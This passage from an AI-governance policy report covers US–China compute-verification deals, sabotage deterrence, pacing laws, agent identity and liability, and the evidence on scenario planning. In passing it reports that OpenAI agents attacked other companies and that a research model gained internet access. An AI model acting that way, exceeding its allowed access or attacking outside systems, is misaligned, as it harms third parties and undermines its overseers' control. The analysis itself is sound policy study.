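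2. Both countries send inspectors to the few companies that design AI chips and the few factories that make them, and the factories sell only to licensed customers.
3. Inspectors trace the existing chips through sales records, and the owners move them to data centres that the other side can monitor.
4. In the early 2030s training resumes under a limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. Companies publish their research methods but keep their models' weights private, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.
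5. In the mid-2030s development stops at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centres.
6. Around 2040, once researchers trust the AIs, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

Verification has to show what the chips are doing as well as where they are. During the first pause, chips may answer users' questions but may not train models. Training normally requires racks of chips to exchange large updates, whereas answering questions mostly requires them to send text. Inspectors could therefore limit how fast data leaves each rack. If each parameter takes up one byte, sending a single update to a model with a trillion parameters would take one second at a terabyte a second, but about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second.

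A developer could get around the limit by compressing its updates or sending them less often, so inspectors would also record the traffic and rerun a random sample to check that an approved model produced it. If they rerun one computation in 1,000, a cheat who needs 3,000 hidden computations has only a 5% chance of escaping notice. However, the inspectors might see trade secrets and private conversations. Cryptographic proofs could avoid this but still take a great deal of computation to produce.

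Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends that an independent team control tests of verification technology and publish failures as well as successes. Amodo Design builds this technology itself, so its own products would face the same scrutiny.

#### How the deal could fall apart

The AI Futures Project expects the agreement to end eventually. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A state might also hide the 1.5% of chips that inspectors can't trace, although the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, and once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university's computers, inspectors can no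 longer find every project.

These deadlines explain why the AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to Plan S, a complete shutdown of frontier development. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the project thinks even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and wants to use that time to make AI safer. It accepts that Plan S would be better if the deal were stable and more capable AIs added danger without helping much with safety.

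The scenario gives a secret Chinese project less than a 10% chance of success and concludes that China wouldn't find it worthwhile. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could gain by slowing the United States down, even if the project failed. This makes cheating more likely than the scenario suggests, even though it doesn't make the project more likely to succeed.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the chips that would accumulate under the deal to fuel piled beside a fire. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. Daniel Kokotajlo's guess of a threefold speed-up in research gives less alarming results. The table shows how long an explosion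 that would have taken a year in 2030 might last if it were delayed.

| Deal ends in | Growth in computing power | Five times faster per tenfold increase | About three times faster per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | Two weeks | Five weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 14 hours | Four days |

Plan A proposes *mutually assured compute destruction* to enforce a deal between the United States and China. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so each country's centres are exposed to the other's forces. The chips need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep working. If either state breaks the deal, both should lose their new chips.

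Forethought doubts that states could detect a breach and destroy the data centres within days, or that they would choose to. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it fears retaliation. Here the same fear could stop China from enforcing the deal, since China would lose its own data centres if it destroyed American ones. It would also fall further behind, because in the scenario it has about half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both have to fall back on the older chips they keep in storage. To prevent a fast rebuild, the two would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and with them most of the physical economy.

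If a third power such as Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction automatically. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy, the same danger as with the Soviet "Dead Hand".

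Forethought leans towards first limiting the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. Its best argument is that governments can add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them. But software is easier to steal than a data centre, and extra computing power may allow safer AI designs whose reasoning people can read. A client unsure which approach is safer has good reason to start by limiting chips, because it can reverse that choice later.

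#### Whether anyone would sign

A critic of the AI Futures Project argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that Plan A gives rivals a way to destroy each other's data centres but no procedure for settling disputes. When the two countries disagree about a risky research method in the scenario, their presidents shout, bargain and threaten until China gives in. Kokotajlo replied that the project would welcome a better procedure, and that even a loose arrangement is better than the present situation. This is reasonable as a comparison of outcomes, but it doesn't explain why a government would let a rival gain the ability to destroy its data centres before knowing how the two sides would settle disputes.

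The critic also worries that governments could read most of what people ask AI. The plan guarantees private use, with no stored conversations, on only 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, about 6% of what OpenAI alone was using in December 2025. Kokotajlo answered that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that only a shutdown could plausibly pose less danger of surveillance.

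China's motive for signing is also uncertain. A country that is falling behind should welcome an enforced tie, but China may not believe it is falling behind. Kokotajlo concedes that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, though it would strengthen America's. In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a US–China AI treaty at 12% by 2030 and 45% by 2040. Plan A needs a treaty in 2029, and that treaty would have to be much more demanding than most of those that would count towards the forecast.

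Smaller states could also hold up the deal. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the European Union would bargain for security guarantees and access to technology. The European government could trade its cooperation on chip-making machines for a real vote.

Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, takes the plan seriously but says that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose it. The plan also attracts detailed objections because it is itself detailed. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, notes that nobody has publicly worked through a competing plan in nearly as much depth, so competing plans may have hidden contradictions that are just as bad.

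### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage should deter any state from seeking AI that would let it dominate the others. Each state watches its rivals' projects. If one state seems close to a decisive lead, the others sabotage its project, starting with covert cyberattacks and moving to missile strikes on data centres only if those fail.

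MAIM needs no treaty and little trust, but it assumes that rivals can see what is happening, agree roughly on what counts as a bid for dominance, and stop fighting once the project is disabled. Nuclear deterrence depends on conditions that are easier to meet. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* explains that a nuclear launch is a clear line to cross and that the other side can see the missiles coming. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that under MAIM a state has to act before its rival succeeds, rather than retaliate afterwards, and has to do so on evidence about what an AI project might soon be able to do.

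A calculation with invented figures shows why poor visibility matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival makes a real bid. Spies would detect a bid 80% of the time, but they would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, that would average 40 real alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of alarms would be real. A state that acted on every alarm would usually sabotage a rival that had made no bid.

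False alarms become more likely as the number of powers grows. Two states watching each other would have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without a real bid. With three states, there are six pairs of watcher and target, and the chance rises to 47%, assuming the alarms are independent.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because none would allow a rival to gain an insurmountable lead. The choice is then between improvised threats and an arrangement with stabilising measures. The original paper suggests several such measures, including agreed steps of escalation, inspections, and building data centres far from cities.

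This is a good argument for preparing those measures but a weaker one for relying on the threat. MAIM suits Closing Window best because that scenario has only two states and a few large targets, but a mistaken attack could also start its war. It does almost nothing in Crowded Network, since nobody can bomb thousands of copies of an open-weight model.

### Slowing down by law

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed within a day, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

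The letter followed a few tense months. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and at least one other company.

OpenAI also responded to the letter as a company, saying that AI might one day advance so fast that the world would have to control the pace (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Agreeing to build a way to slow AI development is much easier than agreeing when to use it, so the statement is little evidence of what OpenAI would do in a close race.

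Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Amodei opposes a general pause but wants laws with these main parts:

- Developers assess the risks of their models, and outsiders test them.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
- The government can block a dangerous training run.
- A developer waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help to build the next one.

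The plan fits Close Race, in which developers skip tests because their rivals might. A law that applies to all of them removes that reason, at least within one country. The plan works less well against foreign rivals. Suppose American developers wait 75 days with each new generation of models, Chinese developers don't wait, and China starts 180 days behind. The American lead falls to 105 days after one generation and 30 after two, and is gone after the third. If the lead starts at 93 days, the gap on Raschka's measure, it is gone after the second. These are worst cases, since human researchers would keep working during the wait.

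Anthropic has separately proposed tighter export controls and action against rivals who train on American models' answers. It argues that these measures might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. A lead that long could offset the loss and, on the same assumptions, would allow between four and nine waits. But it could frighten China into attacking first. Plan A would instead bring China closer to the frontier, and Forethought worries that this would put China in a stronger position if the deal collapsed.

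Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the charge that big companies want rules that keep small ones out. Before the November plan, Fudenberg and Koh had noted that some critics feared intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits.

Compliance costs can burden small companies more than large ones. A cost of $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, but half at one with $100 million. Exempting smaller models would protect start-ups until they approached the frontier. The waiting period, by contrast, would slow Anthropic as well.

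A rule can both protect established companies and make a disaster less likely. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, an industry with fewer firms spends more of its resources on safety. Judging Amodei's motives therefore doesn't settle whether the law would work. The client would learn more by asking who appoints the evaluators and whether a new developer could afford to pass their tests.

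### What one company's pause can show

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer will stop for a safety reason while competitors are close behind. No team in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising delayed its most advanced AI for that reason. The comparison isn't exact, because those teams would have had to give up a decisive prize, while OpenAI gave up 11 days of work.

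OpenAI's 11-day pause provides almost no evidence about how rivals respond to restraint. The leaders were about a month apart, and 11 days of progress comes to less than one point on Epoch AI's index, so public scores couldn't show whether another company had sped up, slowed down or carried on as before. OpenAI was also responding to its own accident, so a competitor without that problem had no particular reason to stop. A pause also doesn't remove existing danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI that has already got ahead of safety research remains dangerous until safety catches up.

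A conditional offer would be a more informative experiment. One company could announce that it will stop for a month if two named rivals do the same and all three let outsiders check the electricity use of their largest data centres. Even a refusal or cheating would provide information. Disclosure helps even without such an offer. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends publishing information about automated AI research, which would let outsiders see a sudden acceleration that might not show up in released models for months.

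### Agreements between companies

Companies could make that kind of offer without new legislation, but existing competition law is an obstacle. American and European law both restrict agreements between competitors to limit output, and a promise to delay a product looks much like one. There is good reason to be suspicious of such promises, because firms in the simulated markets that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied earned more when they all limited output, and a real cartel could describe its restraint as caution.

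The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing reports of security flaws is fairly safe, and common safety tests are usually defensible. Agreeing on release dates is much riskier. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows some restrictive agreements if they promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition. A joint pause might qualify, but the companies' lawyers would have to prove that it prevents a disaster. The European government could press the Commission to publish guidance in advance, because companies might have only days to decide in a crisis.

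Companies could slow down without any agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep pace with safety because each can see what the other is doing and would respond to a breach. Competition law is generally more lenient towards companies that respond independently to public information than towards those that make agreements. Regulators might treat a private exchange of the same information as collusion, but a legal duty to publish it would avoid most of that problem.

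OpenAI made a stronger promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. This could work when one developer is clearly ahead, but when several are about a month apart, each can argue that the others should stop.

### Sharing the gains with those who come second

Developers would have less reason to race if the winner had to share the prize. In the first version of the two-developer race game, a binding promise that the winner will give the loser 16 of its 100 points makes care the better choice for each developer, whatever the other does.

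Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows the outcome. Two developers with equal chances of winning can both gain from such a deal. Once one is 95% likely to win, the same deal leaves it 14.4 points worse off on average, and it may prefer to go without one. A government that wants such a deal should therefore push for it while the leaders are still close, as they were in late 2026.

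The Windfall Clause, proposed in 2020, would have companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Plan A offers other countries data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth in return for following its rules. Both work only if someone can enforce the promise after the winner has become very powerful. In Veld's story, even a richer offer from Washington might have failed because nobody could have enforced it later.

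Money also can't replace security. A developer's investors may accept a share of the profits, but a state that expects its rival to gain control of its weapons wants protection first. Sharing the gains therefore suits Close Race better than Closing Window. In Closing Window, a promise to share would have to come with something the weaker state could keep, such as chips on its own territory.

### Identity, liability and monitoring for AI agents

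None of these deals would stop a fault from spreading among agents already at work. In Crowded Network, people need to know whose agent did what, and someone needs the power to stop it. A basic system would work like this:

1. Every agent carries a digital identity that names the company responsible for it and the model it runs on.
2. Banks, cloud companies and other services check that identity before they let the agent act.
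3. They keep records of important actions, which a monitor running on a different model searches for signs of trouble.
4. If an agent causes harm, the service cuts it off and warns others, and the victims can sue the company behind it.

Telling which AI agent is responsible for a failure is hard, because one company may run 10,000 copies of a model and a copy may start others. LawAI's *How to Count AIs* covers how to tell agents apart and assign liability for them. Whether to respond to one copy or the whole model depends on the fault. If one copy read a malicious website, cutting off that copy may be enough. If the model approves a new type of fraud, every company that uses it needs a warning. An agent ID that recorded only the owner would not show which companies those are.

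Liability gives a company too little reason to be careful when its agents could cause more damage than it can pay for. A company with $10 million can lose no more than that, even if its agents cause $1 billion of damage. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer could charge more for a risky agent or refuse to cover it. It works less well for correlated failures, because the insurer may go bankrupt if thousands of insured agents run on the same model and fail on the same day.

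The system can work without every actor joining. A bank can refuse agents that have no identity, much as web browsers warn users away from sites without a valid security certificate. This gives even the makers of open-weight agents a reason to register. The system won't stop criminals who break in instead of asking for access, and foreign armies won't identify their cyber agents.

Of these interventions, rules for agents are still the easiest for a mid-sized European government to start alone. It could first require them for agents that work on power grids and payments, where a few companies control access. It would also have to fund the warning system, since Vaid's experiments suggest that warnings are much less effective once other agents have seen a cheat succeed.

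## How well scenario planning works and how it misleads

By 1981, 38% of America's 1,000 largest companies reported using scenarios, but hardly anyone had tested whether scenarios improve decisions. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three relevant experiments, all on students. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) still calls experiments extremely rare, although planners can choose from at least 23 ways of building scenarios.

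### What the experiments found

The two oldest experiments produced opposite results on whether scenarios make people more confident in their forecasts. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had MBA students estimate figures such as a company's future market share and give a range around each estimate. Their ranges widened after they worked through scenarios, which suggests that they became less sure of their estimates. Three years later, Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates for long-range forecasts, such as the murder rate in Chicago. Students who had read scenarios were more confident than a control group.

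Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as losses instead of gains. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved the students' ratings of their own decisions more than traditional strategy tools did.

Phadnis and colleagues studied working experts at three one-day workshops for American transport agencies. The experts, who were company heads, transport executives and officials, assessed investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Each answered the same questions before reading any scenario and again after discussing several.

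In the second workshop, 198 of 285 judgements changed, but average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%. In the third, 27 experts chose how firmly to commit money to 13 types of infrastructure. The share of choices for the least flexible strategy, which funds specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%. Support for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23%.

The workshops had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the scenarios. People often answer the same question slightly differently the second time, and these experts had also spent a day hearing one another's arguments. Nobody checked whether the more flexible choices were better, either.

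In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) used a business simulation in which players had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Players who first imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy. If the same is true of governments and AI companies, the current leader will be the hardest to persuade to change strategy.

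*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested scenario training against real events in a forecasting tournament for American intelligence agencies. In the first year, 113 forecasters were randomly assigned to training in scenario thinking, 119 to training in probability and 152 to no training. On a standard measure of error, scenario training improved accuracy by 11% and probability training by 10%. The scenario training took less than an hour and taught people to question assumptions, identify the main causes, imagine the best and worst cases and check that their probabilities added up. This is good evidence that such thinking helps people forecast the answer to a single question, but a full planning exercise involves much more.

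### How much Shell owes to its scenarios

Supporters of scenario planning often point to Shell. In the usual account, which Paltschik repeats, Shell rose from seventh to second among the seven great oil companies by the 1973 crisis, and to first in profitability. But Shell was already second in sales in the 1960s, behind Standard Oil of New Jersey, so the rise must refer to some other measure.

Even a real rise would be hard to credit to the scenarios, because the oil companies also differed in where their oil came from, and some lost far more than others when producer states nationalised their fields. Phadnis and colleagues note that nobody can judge the method by results, because too many outside factors affect them. They also discuss a study that linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, and point out that strong companies may be more likely to plan this way.

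A better test would look for decisions that Shell made before the embargo because of its scenarios, and that rivals with the same information didn't make. Without that evidence, we can reasonably believe that the scenarios helped Shell's managers recognise the crisis, but not that they explain the company's success.

Failed scenario exercises attract less attention than successful ones. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares one of each and concludes that interviews beforehand can help show whether an organisation is ready to listen. The warning signs are managers who defend a failing strategy, put off a hard choice or leave it to someone else. Such interviews are a useful precaution, but with only two cases they have not been proven as a test.

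### Why a detailed story persuades

Suppose a story about an AI war has ten steps, each 90% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 80% per step, the probability is about 11%. Yet each added step can make the story feel more believable by helping to explain the next one. Judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

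In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%), even though its question required an additional event.

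A low probability for one path doesn't make its ending unlikely, since other paths may also lead to it. If four of the ten steps could be replaced by other events with the same effect, only the remaining six would be essential, and their joint probability at 90% each would be 53%. A planner should therefore multiply only the probabilities of the essential steps.

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found a related problem, known as *unpacking*. Specialists and well-informed non-specialists worked through scenarios about the futures of Japan and Canada, including Quebec's possible secession. When the exercise divided broad outcomes into detailed stories, people judged the stories so likely that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%.

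The same thing could happen in an exercise about AI. An official might put the chance of war between two AI powers at 20%. Asked separately about wars that start with a blockade, sabotage, a false alarm or a border clash, the same official might give each 10%, for a total of 40%. The 20% and the 40% can't both be right, but the higher figure isn't necessarily the wrong one, because the list may have reminded the official of a real danger.

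In Tetlock's exercises, unpacking affected "foxes", who draw on many ideas, more than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. Foxes are usually the better forecasters. According to Collins, *Expert Political Judgment* found that when events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. The open-mindedness that helps foxes learn from evidence may also lead them to take too many stories seriously.

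Part of the explanation is the *simulation heuristic*, the habit of judging an event's likelihood by how easily one can imagine it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then considered it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. A vivid scenario can make an event seem more likely even if it contains no new evidence.

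Readers can also *anchor* on one scenario, starting from it and adjusting too little. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) warns that this happens even when planners supply several scenarios, and that frightening ones can crowd out the rest. In the second transport workshop, experts who had worked through only one scenario tended to move towards investments that suited it. When they changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. Some of this effect is circular, because the experts' own group votes determined which investments counted as useful.

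### Remedies with some evidence behind them

One remedy is to look for a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that gives a base rate. In the tournament's fourth year, trained participants were more accurate when they explained a forecast with comparison classes than when they used any other principle they had learned. They may have used comparison classes mostly on easier questions, so the method may not explain all of the added accuracy. Superintelligence has no past cases, but many steps in a scenario do. For example, a planner who writes about a treaty can look up how long earlier arms control treaties lasted.

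Changing the wording can also help. Planners normally ask for extreme but "plausible" outcomes. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 264 people online to give "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" high and low values for two quantities a few months to a year ahead. The table shows the average distance between the high and low values.

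| Wording | UK median house price | Monthly Covid deaths in England |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | about £76,000 | about 5,100 |
| Plausible | about £91,000 | about 7,400 |
| Surprising | about £193,000 | about 25,000 |

The word "plausible" widened the range of answers only slightly, and the difference from "probable" was statistically detectable only for house prices. "Surprising" more than doubled the range, although a few enormous answers raised the Covid average. A wider range isn't automatically more accurate, and the participants weren't experts. Still, the result gives planners an easy way to look beyond familiar futures. After asking how far ahead the leading AI developer could plausibly be in 2030, they can ask what lead would surprise them.

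Schoemaker thought scenarios might reduce overconfidence by exploiting the conjunction fallacy. Vivid stories would make extreme outcomes seem more likely, so people would widen their ranges. But Derbyshire and colleagues report that neither Phadnis's experiments nor their own reproduced this effect. Planners therefore have little reason to expect that adding detail will correct overconfidence. Checking that probabilities add up to 100%, as the tournament's scenario training taught, addresses unpacking more directly.

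### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it made dated predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its quantitative predictions for 2025 by the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. For example, if the scenario expected a test score to rise by 20 points in six months and it took a year, the pace would be 50%.

Averaging by category gave 58–66%, depending on the method. Averaging individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this a worse measure. They also graded their own work, so an outside assessment would be more convincing.

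The predictions differed a great deal in how well they held up:

| Expectation in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants | Companies did release such agents |
| AI scores 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Progress was slower |
| AI companies' revenue grows very quickly | Revenue grew even faster |
| The leading company's valuation soars | It grew at 44% of the predicted pace at first, but was about on trend a few months later |
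| China centralises its AI development by mid-2026 | Chinese laboratories still compete |
| One American company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | In late 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released closely matched models within a month of one another |

The *AI 2027* team gave the updates on revenue and valuation in a reply on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI. The updates show how much a grade can depend on when it is given, since a single funding round can make a company's valuation jump.

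A scenario's grade can also depend on the starting point. The AI Futures Project overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. A later study by the research group METR found that AI tools had slowed experienced developers down. By late 2025, the project estimated that the speed-up had reached the level it had originally assumed for early 2025. The scenario was wrong about the level, but measuring growth from the mistaken starting point arguably makes its forecast of growth look worse than it was.

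For multipolar planning, the assumption that one American company dominates matters more than slow progress on a benchmark. The story's main decision is whether to slow down OpenBrain, and a single committee can make it. With several companies this close together, slowing one might only change which company leads. The assumption may still prove correct, because the gap could be larger among private models.

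*Situational Awareness*, an influential 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also expected too few serious competitors. It predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions: three are on track, one is clearly wrong, two are open and two are too early to judge. The wrong one was the prediction that open models would fade. Two stories don't establish a pattern, but authors are obviously tempted to leave out actors, because a story with fewer of them is easier to write and follow.

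#### What reviewers made of it

A reviewer of *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine agreed that AI would soon be very good at programming but doubted that this would speed up research as much as the scenario claimed. Researchers already have more ideas than computing power to test them, so extra programmers would often wait for experiments to finish. The reviewer expected superhuman programmers to make research 1.2 to 3 times as fast, whereas the scenario made it 5 times as fast.

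The reviewer also objected that a concrete story hides uncertainty. Lifland's 80% range for the time needed to make such programmers fast and cheap enough ran from one month to four years, but the story had to use a single date. This criticism applies to any scenario written as a single path, however good its forecasts are.

The reviewer's scepticism has a mixed record. The reviewer called the analysis behind the scenario's forecast of about $100 billion in revenue in 2027 "very flimsy", but revenue has so far grown faster than forecast.

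Before the scenario came out, forecasters at FutureSearch built their own versions of its timeline models. They expected research bottlenecks, companies' commercial incentives and government intervention to slow progress, and the story seemed far-fetched to them. A year later, they found many of its predictions uncomfortably close to reality.

Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Collier (2026) calls its predictions "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Many people publish forecasts, and readers remember the ones that succeed, so one good essay could be partly luck. A second set of fairly good technical predictions makes luck a less likely explanation. But both works did worse on politics, so their technical record is a poor reason to trust their predictions about how the US and Chinese governments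 will behave.

### Whether stories about a race help to cause it

A scenario can also change the future by influencing what people prepare for. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher's point that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was highly unlikely. Planning for one encourages a state to keep its missiles ready for immediate launch, which raises the risk of accidental war, and the scenarios may have added to that risk.

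Stories about an AI race with China could work in a similar way by persuading officials that second place is worthless. In the two-developer race game, lowering the value of second place was enough to make rushing the better choice, so a scenario that changed only this belief could give an official a reason to race.

Inference Magazine's reviewer doubted that AI would give either country a decisive advantage but accepted that the perception of one might be enough to start an arms race. The reviewer also thought the scenario made American leaders far too pleased about gaining such an advantage, since real leaders would know it could frighten China into a dangerous response, and both governments would want to preserve a stable balance.

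Some senior officials read these stories. In May 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, said in a New York Times interview that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he worried that China might not pause too. Vance may well have held that view before reading the story, but his answer shows that an official can accept its account of the rivalry without adopting its advice against racing.

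The main reply is that avoiding the subject wouldn't remove the incentives to race. Governments can see one another's data centres, chip controls and new models, and they have their own analysts. If careful writers stayed silent, officials would still hear about the race from people who want them to win it. Officials can also learn from a scenario how a race might end in disaster, or what a rival would need before it agreed to stop.

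This is a strong reason to include race scenarios, but it doesn't justify exaggerating a rival's progress or treating its refusal to cooperate as certain. The missile race of the 1950s shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up an arms race. How much a race story changes officials' judgment is unknown. Researchers could measure this by giving officials the same facts either as a race story or as a plain briefing, then asking how much risk they would accept to stay ahead. A planner can reduce the danger with little effort by including a future in which both sides hold back and explaining why each does so.

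### A checklist for clients

A client can use these questions to judge an exercise, preferably before paying for it:

1. **What decision could change?** If officials have already made up their minds, interviews beforehand may reveal it.
2. **What did participants think at the start?** They should write down their choices and reasons before they read anything, then answer the same questions afterwards. A comparison group that discusses the problem without scenarios would make the result much more informative.
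3. **Do the scenarios vary the number of actors and their relations?** Be wary if every future has one leading company or a China that never cooperates.
4. **Did the planners look for surprises?** Ask which outcomes they rejected as implausible, and why.
5. **Do the probabilities add up?** Compare the estimate for a broad outcome with the total for its detailed versions. Then multiply the probabilities of the steps that each ending depends on.
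6. **What happened in similar cases?** Major political steps, such as treaties and preventive attacks, should have base rates, or an explanation of why past cases don't apply.
7. **How uncertain are the dates?** A scenario that says "March 2027" should come with a range, and the client should check whether its plan still works at both ends.
8. **Who will grade the predictions?** Someone other than the authors should do it on a date fixed in advance, and should include the political predictions.
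9. **How would a rival read it?** If the scenarios would make a foreign government expect an attack or a broken promise, the planner should reconsider the assumptions behind them and decide who needs to see the full text.
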